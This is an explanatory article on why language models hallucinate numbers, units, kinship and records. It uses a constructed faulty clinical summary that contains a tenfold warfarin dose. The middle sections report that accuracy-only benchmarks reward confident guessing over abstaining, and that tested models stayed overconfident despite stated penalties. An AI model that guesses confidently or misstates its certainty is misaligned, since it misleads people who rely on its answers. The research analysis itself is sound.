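# How language models get numbers, distances, sex and kinship wrong, and invent records

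## What these errors are

Large language models are the computer systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. People use them to answer factual questions and to draft summaries, reports and case files, but some of what the models produce is false. The output may give the wrong dose or distance, describe a brother as a sister, or cite a document that nobody wrote. Researchers call such errors *hallucinations*, meaning plausible statements that are false or that the available evidence does not support.

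The following case note is a constructed example, and so is the faulty summary after it.

> *Case note:* Mr Daniel Hale, 71, lives alone, 12 km from the clinic. He takes 1.5 mg of warfarin every evening. His sister Ruth collects his tablets on Fridays. In March he fell in the kitchen but did not lose consciousness.

> *Summary:* Mr Hale, 71, lives alone, 12 miles from the clinic, and takes 15 mg of warfarin every evening. His sister-in-law Ruth collects his tablets on Fridays. In March she fell in the kitchen but did not lose consciousness. A scan in 2019 showed nothing abnormal.

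The summary reads well but contains five errors. It places Mr Hale's home about 19 km away instead of 12 km, and multiplies his dose of a blood-thinning drug by ten. It makes Ruth a relative by marriage instead of a blood relative. It changes "he" in the note's last sentence to "she", so the fall seems to be Ruth's, since she is the only woman in the summary. It also includes a 2019 scan that isn't in the note.

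### Conflation, fabrication and miscalculation

The changes to the distance, the dose, the kinship term and the pronoun are *conflations*, because each replaces one real value or category with another, as in mixing up miles and kilometres or sisters and sisters-in-law. The scan is a *fabrication*, a hallucination that supplies something with no real counterpart. "Fabrication" here doesn't imply an intent to deceive. The scan is also an *invented record*, because it takes the form of an entry that a reader would expect to find in a hospital's files. A citation to a judgment that no court gave is another example.

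*Fine-grained Hallucination Detection and Editing for Language Models* (2024) distinguishes entity errors, which name the wrong person, place or thing, from relation errors, which get the link between entities wrong. An editor can often fix either by changing a phrase, but has to delete an invented statement because it has no correct version to restore.

Ruth's kinship to Mr Hale and the distance from his home to the clinic are both *relational facts*, which link two or more things. A sentence can get the relation wrong even when it names those things correctly. The annotation guide in *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate across Languages?* (2025) gives the example "Barack Obama is the wife of Michelle Obama". Both names are right and the two are married, but the word "wife" makes the sentence false. *A Survey on Hallucination in Large Language Models* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2023) also counts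 the claim that Thomas Edison invented the light bulb as a relational error, because he improved on earlier designs.

The summary contains no plain miscalculations, which are a separate kind of error. Suppose a social worker asks the model for the round-trip distance from Mr Hale's home to the clinic, and it answers 26 km because it took the right figure from the note but doubled it wrongly. In *PRISM*, a test set of 9,448 items, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) treat such a failure as a reasoning error, because the model has the necessary facts but combines them badly. They distinguish it from missing knowledge, wrong knowledge and failure to follow instructions. Huang and colleagues classify the same sort of mistake differently. They call a worked equation in which 8 divided by 2 comes out as 3 a "logical inconsistency", and place it in the same family as a summary that departs from its source.

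A wrong figure seldom shows which kind of error produced it. The 15 mg could be a lost decimal point, a failed unit conversion, or a dose with no basis in anything. Perhaps for this reason, there is no generally accepted definition of numerical hallucination. Shao, Lu and Yang (2025), in *Benford's Curse*, note this and list what the term loosely covers: miscounting, copying a number incorrectly, substituting one number for another, and fabricating values. Other papers classify these errors differently. *FRED* (2025), a method for finding and correcting errors in financial text, adds "Numerical" and "Temporal" types to the fine-grained scheme because it lacked them. *When Financial Fine-tuning Fails* (2026) assigns an unsupported "3.3 billion" to one level of its scale and an unsupported "growth of 11%" to another. Rates of numerical hallucination reported in two papers may well cover different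 mistakes.

The broader word, "hallucination", is hardly more settled. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) cites a survey of fourteen bibliographic databases in which Maleki and colleagues found no consistent usage. In *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026) audited papers with "hallucination" in the title from five leading conferences, and only 35% defined it as a confident or plausible error. They want to restrict the word to confident errors. Under their definition, "I am not sure, but maybe 15 mg" is an expression of uncertainty rather than a hallucination, even though the figure is wrong, because the reader can tell from the wording that it may be wrong. Of the 24 first authors who answered their survey, 23 agreed that researchers should separate the two, and four said they had done so in their own work.

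Kim and colleagues also divide hallucinations by whether rephrasing the question can bring out the right answer. They ask the model the same question in different wordings and vary the instructions and settings, without adding any hint. About ten wordings are enough for a stable result. If some version brings out the right answer, the model had the information in usable form, and they call the error a "semantic illusion". If every version brings out a confident wrong answer, they call it a "confabulation", a clinical term for false memories that fill a gap. The second label holds only for the wordings tried, since another might still bring out the right answer. Conflation and fabrication describe the text itself, and either could be a semantic illusion or a confabulation.

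### Errors against the world and errors against a source

The faulty summary is wrong because it departs from the note, even if what it says about Mr Hale is true. Other hallucinations get facts about the world wrong. Huang and colleagues call a departure from the supplied text or instructions a *faithfulness* error, and a conflict with verifiable facts a *factuality* error. The term "hallucination" first referred to faithfulness errors. In *A Unified Definition of Hallucination*, Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2025) trace it to machine translation, where it meant a translation unrelated to the original. Its meaning widened to cover false statements in general as models became more capable.

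Belikova and Rykov (2026), in *Mycelium*, observe that a statement can be true but unsupported by its source, or supported by its source but false. Mr Hale may have had a scan in 2019 at a hospital whose files were never seen by whoever wrote the note. A summary that mentions the scan would then be true on that point but unfaithful to the note. If the doctor wrote 1.5 mg when the prescription was for 2.5 mg, a faithful summary repeats the wrong dose.

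Liu and colleagues try to cover both standards with one definition. They split a model's output *y*, given an input *x*, into separate claims. They then specify a reference world *W*, which is whatever counts as true for the task, and a policy *P* for deciding which source prevails when two conflict. Given *W* and *P*, a truth function *T*(*x*, *c*) labels each claim *c* true, false or unknown. The output contains a hallucination if at least one claim is labeled false.

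Under this definition, whether the scan counts as a hallucination depends on the choice of *W*. If the note is treated as the complete record of Mr Hale's history, the claim that he had a scan is false. If the note is only part of a larger file, the claim's truth value is unknown, and Liu and colleagues do not automatically count unknown claims as hallucinations. A definition that includes unsupported statements covers the claim in both cases. That seems the better choice for case files, because nobody at the clinic can safely act on a scan that the note does not record.

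Researchers who study summaries also separate *intrinsic* errors, which contradict the source, from *extrinsic* ones, which the source neither confirms nor contradicts. The wrong dose is intrinsic and the scan is extrinsic. A checker can catch the wrong dose by comparing two figures, but has to read the whole note to confirm that it mentions no scan, which takes longer the longer the file is.

Which standard applies depends on the task. A *closed-book question* is one that the model must answer from its training alone, without documents or search, so the answer is judged only against facts about the world. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues, 2026) tests a model on short factual questions without giving it reference answers, retrieved documents or search results. The model may *abstain*, or decline to answer, by writing "IDK". In a *grounded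 task*, such as summarising the case note, the output must agree with a text that the user supplies. Much everyday use mixes the two, as when a chatbot answers partly from web pages it has found and partly from its training.

### How a model produces a sentence

Before a model processes text, software splits it into *tokens*. A token is a word, part of a word or a punctuation mark. *A practical risk framework for large language model use* (Sharpton, Davis and Alexiev, 2026) gives the rule of thumb that 1,000 English words make roughly 1,300 tokens. The splits vary from model to model, and a quantity such as "1.5 mg" may be split into separate tokens for a digit, a point, another digit and a unit.

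The model uses the tokens so far to compute a probability for each possible next token. The program selects one, appends it, and runs the computation again on the longer text. This loop, called *next-token prediction*, produces a dose the same way it produces a greeting. When the model summarises the case note, it predicts from text that includes the note, so it can copy most details correctly. But a bare model has no separate step that compares the finished sentence with the note or with the world.

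The probabilities come from training, which has two broad stages. In *pretraining*, developers adjust the model on enormous collections of text until it predicts the next token well, and it learns grammar, style and many facts along the way. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) points out that this text doesn't label statements as true or false. The model has to approximate the overall pattern of fluent language from examples.

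A pretrained model completes text, which is not quite the same as answering questions, and later training closes part of that gap. Huang and colleagues describe how developers first train the model on pairs of instructions and suitable responses. Developers then use people's rankings of answers to build a second model that predicts which answers people will prefer, and adjust the first model towards answers that score well. These steps make the model more helpful and can reduce false statements, but it still generates text one token at a time. Many assistants can now also search the web, retrieve documents or run code, though Sharpton and colleagues caution that a model with such tools can still misread the page it has retrieved.

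### Why readers miss them

People usually judge whether to trust a document by its surface features. A misspelt name or a sentence without a verb suggests that the writer was careless, so the reader slows down. Language models rarely make such mistakes, even when their facts are wrong. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) explain in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* that models learn regularities such as spelling and grammar, which recur throughout the training text, but err on one-off details such as a person's birthday, which follow no pattern.

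Kim and colleagues conclude that because current models are "fluent by default", readers can no longer use fluency to tell good output from bad, and a confident error gives them no cue to check. Sharpton and colleagues likewise point out that a model presents an invented citation as smoothly as a real one.

Each error in the constructed summary is also plausible. People can live 12 miles from a clinic or have a sister-in-law collect their tablets. The pronoun is grammatical because the previous sentence mentions a woman. A pharmacist might question the 15 mg figure, but a social worker probably would not. The date makes the scan somewhat more believable, because a precise year suggests that somebody looked it up.

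Quantities written in a professional format raise the same difficulty. *When Financial Fine-tuning Fails* has a class of "covert" fabrications for amounts such as "1011 million", which follow the conventions of a financial report but have no currency sign. It finds them by extracting the numbers and checking each against the source. That method would catch the 15 mg but miss an error that leaves the number unchanged. In an example constructed by Liu and colleagues, a news article reports that a company had revenue of $2.1 billion, below the $2.3 billion that analysts expected. The summary keeps the $2.1 billion but reports that the company exceeded expectations. The method would also miss the distance error in the case note, where the figure is still 12 and only the unit changes.

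Researchers have proposed four explanations for such errors, and different explanations fit different lines of the summary. Kalai and colleagues argue that one-off facts follow no pattern a model could use to predict them, and that tests reward guessing when they give "I don't know" no more credit than a wrong answer. *Numeracy in Large Language Models* (2026) attributes the errors to models processing a number as a piece of text rather than as a value. A third explanation is that a model can reproduce the words "his sister Ruth" without a stable set of family links that would keep Ruth his sister, and him a man, in every later sentence. The fourth is that models fail to recognise what they don't know, so a model with no information about a scan invents one, including its year, instead of leaving the scan out.

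## First explanation: prediction and scoring reward guessing

The first explanation is that hallucinations are guesses that both pretraining and testing encourage. Adam Tauman Kalai, Ofir Nachum, Santosh Vempala and Edwin Zhang made this case in a preprint from OpenAI in September 2025, and again in *Nature* in April 2026. In one example, they asked the chatbot DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew. It gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in autumn.

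*Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) had already derived a minimum hallucination rate for pretrained models, but its version had no questions and no way to abstain. The preprint added both, along with the argument about tests. The *Nature* article keeps the theorems and adds an experiment on four commercial models. It also renames the proposed remedy from "explicit confidence targets" to "open-rubric" evaluation, and leaves out the preprint's denial that hallucination is inevitable. Three of the four authors work or have worked at OpenAI, according to the article.

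### Generating answers and recognising them

A model that produces only correct answers must, in effect, be able to tell correct answers from wrong ones. Kalai and colleagues formalize this with a test called Is-It-Valid. Each item pairs a question with a proposed answer, and the task is to label the answer valid or wrong. Half the items come from the training data, which they assume has no errors. The other half pair a question with one of its wrong answers, each equally likely to be picked. "I don't know" counts as a valid answer.

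Any language model can take this test, because it assigns a probability to every possible answer. The authors label an answer valid if the model's probability for it exceeds a threshold, 1/*e*, and wrong otherwise. They then prove that

*err* ≥ 2 × *iiv* − *v*/*e* − *δ*

where the symbols have these meanings:

- *err* is the probability that the model gives a wrong answer when it answers a question itself.
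- *iiv* is the share of Is-It-Valid items that the model mislabels.
- *v* is the largest number of valid answers to any question, and *e* is the smallest number of wrong ones. For birthdays *v* is 2 (the right date and "I don't know") and *e* is 364, ignoring 29 February.
- *δ* measures calibration, the agreement between a model's confidence and how often it is right. Take every answer to which the model gives a probability above 1/*e*. *δ* is the gap between the total probability that the model gives these answers and the total that the training distribution gives them.

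The factor of 2 arises because wrong answers make up half the test. If the model labels a wrong date as valid, it has given that date a probability above 1/364. But that date makes up only 1/728 of the test items for that person, which is half of 1/364. Each such mistake therefore adds at least twice as much to *err* as to *iiv*.

The model can also mislabel a right answer by giving it a probability below the threshold. A calibrated model gives its low-probability answers about as much total probability as the training data do. Valid answers can account for at most *v*/*e* of that total, because there are few of them and each is below the threshold, so the rest must go to wrong answers.

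As an example, suppose a model knows nothing about a group of people and spreads its probability evenly over 365 dates. Each date gets 1/365, just under the threshold of 1/364, so the model labels every date as wrong. That label is correct for the wrong answers, which make up half the test, and incorrect for the valid ones, so *iiv* is 0.5. No answer is above the threshold, so *δ* is 0. The bound gives an error rate of at least 1 − 2/364, or 99.5%. The true rate is 364/365, or 99.7%.

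### Facts that appear only once

To apply the bound to real text, one needs to know how often a model will encounter people whose birthdays are absent from its training data. Kalai and colleagues note in their proof that the model's output cannot depend on such a person's birthday, so the date can be treated as if it were picked at random after training. Whatever probabilities the model assigns, it will then mislabel half the test items about that person on average.

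The training data give an estimate of how common such people are. Alan Turing devised the method, now called the Good-Turing estimate, and I. J. Good published it in 1953. It estimates the probability that the next observation will be something new as the share of observations that occur exactly once. If one statement is removed at random from a collection, the chance that it concerns somebody the remaining statements never mention equals the share of statements about people mentioned only once. The chance is almost the same for the next statement added to the collection.

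Suppose a training collection holds 100 million statements of people's birthdays. Four million well-known people appear 20 times each, which accounts for 80 million statements. Another 20 million people appear once each, perhaps in an obituary. Their birthdays are *singleton facts*, facts that appear exactly once in the training data. The singleton share is 20% of statements, although these facts cover 83% of the people. Counting by statements is right if users ask about people in proportion to how often the text mentions them.

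For arbitrary facts of this kind the authors prove that, with at least 99% probability,

*err* ≥ *s* − 2/*e* − (35 + 6 ln *N*)/√*N* − *δ*

Here *s* is the singleton share, *N* is the number of training examples, and ln is the natural logarithm. With the invented counts, *s* is 0.200, 2/*e* is 0.005 and the term with *N* is 0.015, so a perfectly calibrated model must give a wrong birthday at least 18% of the time. The paper also describes a calibrated model that would be wrong at most 20.1% of the time for these counts, so the singleton share is close to the lowest error rate a calibrated model can achieve. The estimate needs a lot of data, because with only 10,000 statements the term with *N* is 0.90, which is too large for the bound to be useful.

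The constructed model has a perfect memory, so it answers correctly for all 24 million people in the collection, including those who appear only once. It makes errors only about people who are not in the collection. The singletons matter because their number indicates how many such people there are likely to be. A real model may also misremember a birthday it saw once, which would raise its error rate.

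Adding "I don't know" to the training text does not solve the problem. A calibrated model learns to abstain about as often as the writers of the text did. That frequency reflects what they knew, which may have little to do with what the model has failed to learn.

### What the bound assumes

The proof requires the facts to be arbitrary, so that nothing else in the text helps to predict them. It assumes one fixed way of writing each answer. It also assumes that the training examples are questions with answers, in the same proportions as users will ask them, and that the training data contain no falsehoods. Kalai and colleagues call the last two assumptions unrealistic, but expect more errors when either fails.

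Calibration matters most, because the bound does not constrain a model with a large *δ*. Pretraining tends to keep *δ* small because it minimises a loss that falls as the model gives the training text higher probability. If *δ* were large, multiplying all the above-threshold probabilities by a common factor and rescaling so that the total stays at 1 would lower the loss. A well-trained model should have no such easy gain left. OpenAI's preprint supports this with a reprinted chart in which GPT-4's confidence on multiple-choice questions matched its accuracy well after pretraining and less well after reinforcement learning. Kalai and colleagues report that a later empirical study by Miao and Kearns largely corroborates the link between hallucination, singletons and calibration.

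The bound therefore applies to pretrained models. Later training could in principle teach an assistant to say "I don't know" about all people who don't appear in its pretraining text. Such a model would not invent birthdays, but it would be badly calibrated in the sense of *δ*, because it would no longer imitate that text.

### The dispute over inevitability

Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024) claim to have proved, in *Hallucination is Inevitable*, that no training can remove hallucination. They define a hallucination as any mismatch between a model's output and a "ground truth" function, which assigns one correct output to every input. To construct such a function, they number all the models, at every stage of their training, and all possible questions. They then set the correct answer to question 1 to anything except model 1's answer, the correct answer to question 2 to anything except model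 2's answer, and so on, so that every model gets at least one question wrong. With a small change to the construction, every model gets infinitely many wrong.

The proof is sound, but it has little bearing on a clinic's doses, because it defines the truth so as to contradict the models. Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*, accept the theorem but dispute its practical meaning. Infinitely many questions can have a tiny combined probability of being asked. A model that failed on every question longer than a million words would fail on infinitely many questions, but hardly anyone would ever ask one. Suzuki and colleagues prove that enough good training data, with a suitable algorithm and some prior knowledge of how long inputs tend to be, can bring the probability of hallucination as close to zero as one likes. They conclude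 that when hallucinations cause trouble in practice, the data or the algorithm must be at fault. Their theorem describes what sufficient data would achieve, and a corpus with many singletons is not sufficient.

OpenAI's preprint gives a simpler argument that hallucination isn't inevitable. A system that answers only from a database of questions and answers, uses a calculator for arithmetic, and says "I don't know" to everything else would never hallucinate. OpenAI's accompanying post adds that it can be easier for a small model to know its limits. A model that knows no Māori can decline a question in Māori, whereas one that knows some has to work out how far to trust its answer.

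These positions conflict less than the papers' titles suggest. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that a model that never answers never hallucinates, and that their general theorem does not cover models that draw on external knowledge. Their claim is about "useful" models, which must at some point answer a question outside their training data, whereas OpenAI's database answers only a fixed set of questions. A system can therefore avoid hallucination by declining enough questions, but these theorems do not establish how many a real assistant would have to decline. The number it actually declines depends on its later training.

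### Why a guess beats "I don't know"

Kalai and colleagues argue that hallucination persists, despite the many techniques that reduce it after pretraining, because of how developers grade models. Most tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for anything else. On such a test, a random guess at a birthday earns 1/365 of a point on average, while "I don't know" earns nothing. They prove that under right-or-wrong grading, abstaining never gives the best expected score, whatever the model believes about the answer.

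A penalty for wrong answers changes the sum. Let a correct answer earn 1 point, "I don't know" earn 0, and a wrong answer cost *t*/(1 − *t*) points, where *t* is a chosen confidence threshold. A model that is right with probability *c* can expect

*c* − (1 − *c*) × *t*/(1 − *t*)

points from answering. This is above zero exactly when *c* is greater than *t*. The table works it out for several levels of confidence.

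| Threshold *t* | Penalty | Random birthday guess | 60% sure | 80% sure | 95% sure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (plain accuracy) | 0 | 0.003 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| 0.5 | 1 | −0.99 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −2.99 | −0.60 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −8.97 | −3.00 | −1.00 | 0.50 |

(The preprint prints a penalty of 2 for *t* = 0.75, but the formula gives 3, the figure in the *Nature* article.)

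The American SAT once had penalties of this kind, and several Indian entrance exams have used them. The authors propose stating the penalty in the question itself, which they call an *open rubric*, and doing so in the tests that developers already use rather than in separate hallucination tests. The right threshold depends on the stakes, because a made-up acronym does less harm than a made-up weight limit for a lift. If a test doesn't state its threshold, a model can lose points for assuming a different one. With an open rubric, the same model can guess when wrong answers carry no penalty and hold back when the penalty is high, as students do.

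### The experiment on SimpleQA

The *Nature* article tests whether open rubrics would give developers a reason to adopt a method that reduces hallucination. It uses SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, and four models: Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. The authors ran the queries in February 2026 with default settings, and GPT-4.1 graded the answers.

The method is a consistency check in which a model answers each question twice, independently, and then judges whether its two answers agree. If they do, the first answer stands; otherwise the output becomes "I don't know". In the closed-rubric condition the models saw only the question. In the open-rubric condition the prompt also stated how much credit abstaining would earn, with thresholds of 0, 0.5, 0.75 and 0.9. At a threshold of 0, it told the models always to make their best guess. Credit of *t* for abstaining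 creates the same incentive as a penalty of *t*/(1 − *t*) for errors.

The table gives the mean scores for penalties of 0 and 1, first without the check and then with it.

| Model | Closed rubric, no penalty | Closed rubric, penalty 1 | Open rubric, no penalty | Open rubric, penalty 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.43 → 0.52 | 0.71 → 0.73 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.05 → 0.28 | 0.50 → 0.51 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
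| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.02 → 0.21 | 0.49 → 0.51 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.07 → 0.14 | 0.46 → 0.47 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

The check lowers every model's score under a closed rubric with no penalty, which is ordinary accuracy, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject it. But it also removes many errors. With a penalty of 1, the score is the share of right answers minus the share of wrong ones, so the difference between the first two columns is the error rate. The check cuts GPT-5's error rate from about 44% to 14% and Gemini's from about 28% to 9%.

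With an open rubric, the check raises the score in every case, including at penalties of 3 and 9. At those two penalties, all four models scored below zero without the check, so they would have done better by never answering. They were far too confident even though the prompt had told them the penalty for a mistake.

The result for the open rubric with no penalty is weaker than it looks. The models were told never to abstain, so the authors replaced the consistency check with a step in which the model picks the better of its two answers. The result therefore shows the benefit of a second attempt. Under the closed rubric with a penalty of 1, all four models also score higher with the check, so the penalty alone is enough to reverse the incentive. Announcing the penalty also raised every model's score before any check, with GPT-5's rising from 0.05 to 0.18.

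### Whether leaderboards shape training

The experiment shows which methods a scoring rule would favour. It didn't involve training a model, so it can't show that scoring rules made today's models guess. To support that claim, Kalai and colleagues rely on a review of ten benchmarks from four prominent leaderboards. Nine give no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, uses another model to grade answers to real users' requests on a ten-point scale. Its instructions suggest a 3 or 4 for an answer that doesn't help the user, and a 5 or 6 for a fair answer that contains hallucinations.

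Developers do pay attention to these tests. Google and OpenAI have both published results on several of them, and Google used plain accuracy on SimpleQA as a headline figure for Gemini 3, although SimpleQA's creators did not intend that use. The authors add that developers optimise such scores throughout their work, from choosing data to choosing algorithms. This claim is credible because they have worked at OpenAI, but their evidence is the published benchmark results, not a record of how any developer chose between two models.

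Their comparison of two OpenAI models offers evidence both for and against this explanation. On SimpleQA, o4-mini answered 20.6% of the questions correctly and 76.8% wrongly. The newer GPT-5-mini answered 16.0% correctly and 20.8% wrongly, and declined the rest. A leaderboard sorted by accuracy would put o4-mini first, despite its far higher error rate. When the prompt told both models to guess, GPT-5-mini scored slightly higher, with 21.8% correct against 20.2%, so its lower original score came from abstaining, not from knowing less. But OpenAI released GPT-5-mini despite that lower score. The authors also acknowledge that hallucination rates have fallen substantially since the early models, while accuracy remained the usual measure.

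Scoring rules are therefore probably one influence among several. OpenAI concedes in its post that evaluations "do not directly cause hallucinations". A direct test would be to train two copies of a model that differ only in the scoring rule used to select and tune them, and compare how often each one guesses.

### Errors on common and derivable facts

The singleton argument correctly predicts that models rarely get country capitals wrong, since capitals appear so often in training text that almost none are singletons. It explains invented references much less well. Authors publicise their work, so the title of a book or article tends to turn up on personal pages, in CVs and in other people's bibliographies. Few references should therefore be singletons, yet Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that references have been a prominent source of hallucinations. This does not contradict the bound,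 which is only a minimum, but something else must be producing the errors. Kalai and colleagues suggest that a neural network stores such titles less reliably than a database would.

Their second bound applies to poor models. If no setting of a model's parameters lets it separate valid answers from wrong ones, it must produce errors however much data it is trained on. Their example is a trigram model, a type common in the 1980s and 1990s, which predicts each word from the two before it. Given "She lost it and was completely out of", it uses only "out of", which doesn't indicate whether "her mind" or "his mind" should follow. Over an even mix of such sentences about men and women, it must be wrong at least half the time. A modern model can use the whole sentence, so this limit doesn't explain why the summary of Mr Hale's case note changed "he" to "she".

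Nothing was missing from that note either. The model only had to copy the distance, the dose and Ruth's family relationship, or double 12 km for the round trip. Guessing under uncertainty doesn't explain mistakes like these well, because the answer is in the prompt or follows from it.

OpenAI's preprint illustrates such a mistake with a request to count the Ds in "DEEPSEEK". In ten trials, DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model trained to write out intermediate steps before it answers, spelled the word letter by letter and reached the correct answer, 1. The preprint attributes the difficulty to the model receiving the word as a few tokens, such as D/EEP/SEE/K, rather than as eight letters.

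## Second explanation: models handle quantities, units and distances as text

The second explanation is that models read and write quantities as pieces of text, as they do the word "DEEPSEEK", and have to infer from patterns in text how large each quantity is. *Numeracy in Large Language Models*, a survey from August 2026, separates two abilities that this requires. One is connecting a numeral to its value, so that 0.5, 1/2 and 50% count as the same quantity. The other is doing arithmetic correctly on those values. A model that is weak in either can write a number that has the right format but the wrong size.

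### How a number becomes tokens

Many models split text using byte-pair encoding, which builds its vocabulary by repeatedly merging the neighbouring symbols that occur together most often. This works well for words, but it splits numbers by how often digit sequences occur, regardless of place value. In the survey's example, 12345 may be a single token because it is common, while 12346 becomes 123 and 46.

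Other models split numbers by a fixed rule. *Categorical Perception in Large Language Model Hidden States* (2026) shows that Llama 3 has one token each for 9, 10, 99 and 100, while Gemma and Qwen use a separate token for every digit. *A Triadic Suffix Tokenization Scheme for Numerical Reasoning* (2026) describes a drawback of longer tokens. A tokenizer may split 100400 into 100 and 400, and the model then has to work out from what follows that the first token is a count of thousands.

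A model represents each token as a list of values learned in training, and nothing in the design places the list for 10 between those for 9 and 11. The survey reports that researchers can partly recover a number's magnitude from deeper layers, so models learn some of this ordering. Next-token prediction teaches it only weakly. If the training text has "1.5 mg", a model that favours 1.6 gets the same penalty as one that favours 1.9 equally strongly, because the penalty depends only on the probability of the correct token.

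Writing numbers is also difficult because a one-character slip can multiply a quantity by ten. Each place in a numeral is worth ten times the place to its right, so dropping the point from 1.5 makes it 15, and adding a zero to the end of 150 makes it 1,500.

The order in which digits are written also matters. The sum of 4,872 and 5,127 is 9,999, but raising the second number to 5,128 makes it 10,000, which changes the first digit and the length of the answer. People adding on paper start from the right and carry, whereas a model that answers directly has to write the first digit before any of the others.

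How a tokenizer groups digits affects which additions models get wrong. *AI-rithmetic* (2026) examined additions in which models lined up the digits in the wrong columns. GPT-5 was markedly more accurate when the length of the numbers was a multiple of three, which fits a tokenizer that groups digits in threes. GPT-4o and Claude Opus 4.1 showed the same pattern. Models that appear to split numbers into single digits did not, but they tended to make more of these column errors overall.

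### 9.11 and 9.9

The best-known failure of this kind is the claim that 9.11 is greater than 9.9. The survey attributes it to tokenization. A tokenizer often splits 9.11 into "9", "." and "11", and 9.9 into "9", "." and "9", so a model that compares the final tokens judges 9.11 to be greater because 11 is greater than 9. Ordinary text may encourage the mistake, since version 9.11 of a program comes after version 9.9.

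Tokenization is probably not the whole cause. *Even Heads Fix Odd Errors* (2025) studied a similar error, "9.11 > 9.8", in the small model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. It hypothesized that the error depends on the prompt's format, and compared the bare question with the same question after a "Q:". The digits are the same in both versions, so if the format determines the answer, the way the tokenizer splits the numbers cannot be the only cause.

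For current models, the pair is mainly of historical interest. The survey's introduction still gives it as a failure of state-of-the-art systems, but its own tests of GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 measure decimal comparison in general and report no result for that pair. Each model was reliable up to some number of digits, and Opus 4.6 kept its accuracy at 90% or more for much longer decimals than the other two. All three models now have newer versions.

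Models still have trouble with long numbers in other tasks. The survey used questions on basic operations with whole numbers, decimals, fractions and scientific notation, and separated those with numbers of ordinary length from those with longer numbers.

| Model | Exactly right, ordinary lengths | Exactly right, longer numbers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 76.6% | 40.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 82.2% | 50.0% |
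| Gemini 3, minimal reasoning | 92.5% | 63.4% |
| Gemini 3, high reasoning | 86.4% | 85.0% |

GPT-5.4 still got 65.2% of the digits right on the longer numbers, so many of its wrong answers must have looked close to the correct ones. Extended reasoning nearly closed the gap for Gemini but used 21 times as many tokens per question. It helped much more with following procedures than with recognising values, presumably because the model could write down carries and intermediate results. Extended reasoning lowered the score on numbers of ordinary length.

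In every configuration, the models were better at recognising, comparing and converting values than at arithmetic and operations on digits. This is evidence against the simplest version of this explanation, that models do not represent size at all. It also does not explain the errors in the case note, since copying a dose requires no arithmetic.

Finding a number in a longer text is a separate skill. On questions about lists of 100 numbers, GPT-5.4 scored 98.3% and Opus 4.6 scored 33.9%, although Opus was ahead on the basic operations. Some of the survey's scores may reflect how models present their answers more than how well they handle numbers. Opus 4.6 unexpectedly did better on word problems with an extra clause (85.5%) than on plain ones (75.7%).

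### Benford's law and the digit 1

Some wrong digits are likelier than others. In 1881 the astronomer Simon Newcomb noticed that the early pages of logarithm tables, for numbers beginning with 1, were more worn than the rest. The physicist Frank Benford confirmed the pattern in 1938 on more than 20 sets of data. Under what is now Benford's law, the probability that a number begins with the digit *d* is

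*P*(*d*) = log₁₀(1 + 1/*d*)

Under Benford's law, the first digit is 1 in 30.1% of numbers, 2 in 17.6% and 9 in 4.6%. Steady growth is one cause of this pattern, because a town has to double to get from 10,000 people to 20,000 but grow by only a ninth to get from 90,000 to 100,000.

In *Benford's Curse*, Shao and colleagues asked whether models pick up this skew from their training text. They measured how often each digit occurs in Olmo-Mix-1124, a 22.4-terabyte collection used to train the open OLMo 2 models, and found a close match to Benford's law. They then built a test in which a preference for small digits could bring no advantage. It has seven tasks:

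- addition and subtraction
- multiplication
- division
- evaluating a formula
- finding a root to the nearest whole number
- solving a linear equation
- continuing a sequence

Each task has more than 1,000 questions, and the digits 0 to 9 appear equally often across all the correct answers. An unbiased model would write each digit about 10% of the time.

Shao and colleagues gave the test to six open models, and small digits were too frequent in the output of all of them. In Mistral-7B's answers the share of 1s was often above 12%, while 8s and 9s were scarce. The skew was stronger still at the first wrong digit, the place where an incorrect answer first departs from the correct one. There the digits came close to Benford's law. (The analysis left out OLMo and Llama 3.1, which can write several digits in one token.)

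A model would produce this pattern if it fell back on common digits whenever its calculation gave no clear result. But products and quotients tend to begin with small digits, so a model that did the wrong calculation correctly would also produce too many 1s.

The bias also appears in copying, where that alternative does not apply. Shao and colleagues asked Llama-3.1-8B to double the last number in a list that ended 2.95, 1.81, 8.26. The model picked 1.81 instead of 8.26, but when the list ended 7.43, 8.51, 1.05, it correctly picked 1.05. Across many such lists, it was more accurate when the digit it had to reproduce was a 1 or a 2 than when it was an 8 or a 9. Copying a distance from a case note is a similar task.

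To find where the preference arises, they used the *logit lens*, a technique that skips the remaining layers and predicts the next token directly from the model's internal state after a given layer. In cases where 1 and other digits were equally probable at some intermediate layer, the probability of a 1 then rose faster than that of a 3 or a 6, mostly in the last few layers. In those layers the preference followed the output of the feed-forward network, which processes each position in the text separately. It had little to do with attention, which brings in information from other positions.

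A feed-forward network consists of many small units called neurons. Shao and colleagues scored each neuron by how strongly its output favoured each digit, and the combined scores correlated at 0.949 with the digit frequencies in the training corpus. This is only modest evidence, because the correlation covers at most ten digits.

They then switched off the 0.01% of neurons that most favoured the digit 1, but only while the model was writing digits. They tested four models on four of the tasks, and the share of 1s fell in all 16 combinations. Some wrong answers also became right. In one problem, the model had reduced an equation to 366*k* = 5,856 and given *k* as 161. With the neurons off, it left out the extra 1 and gave the correct answer, 16.

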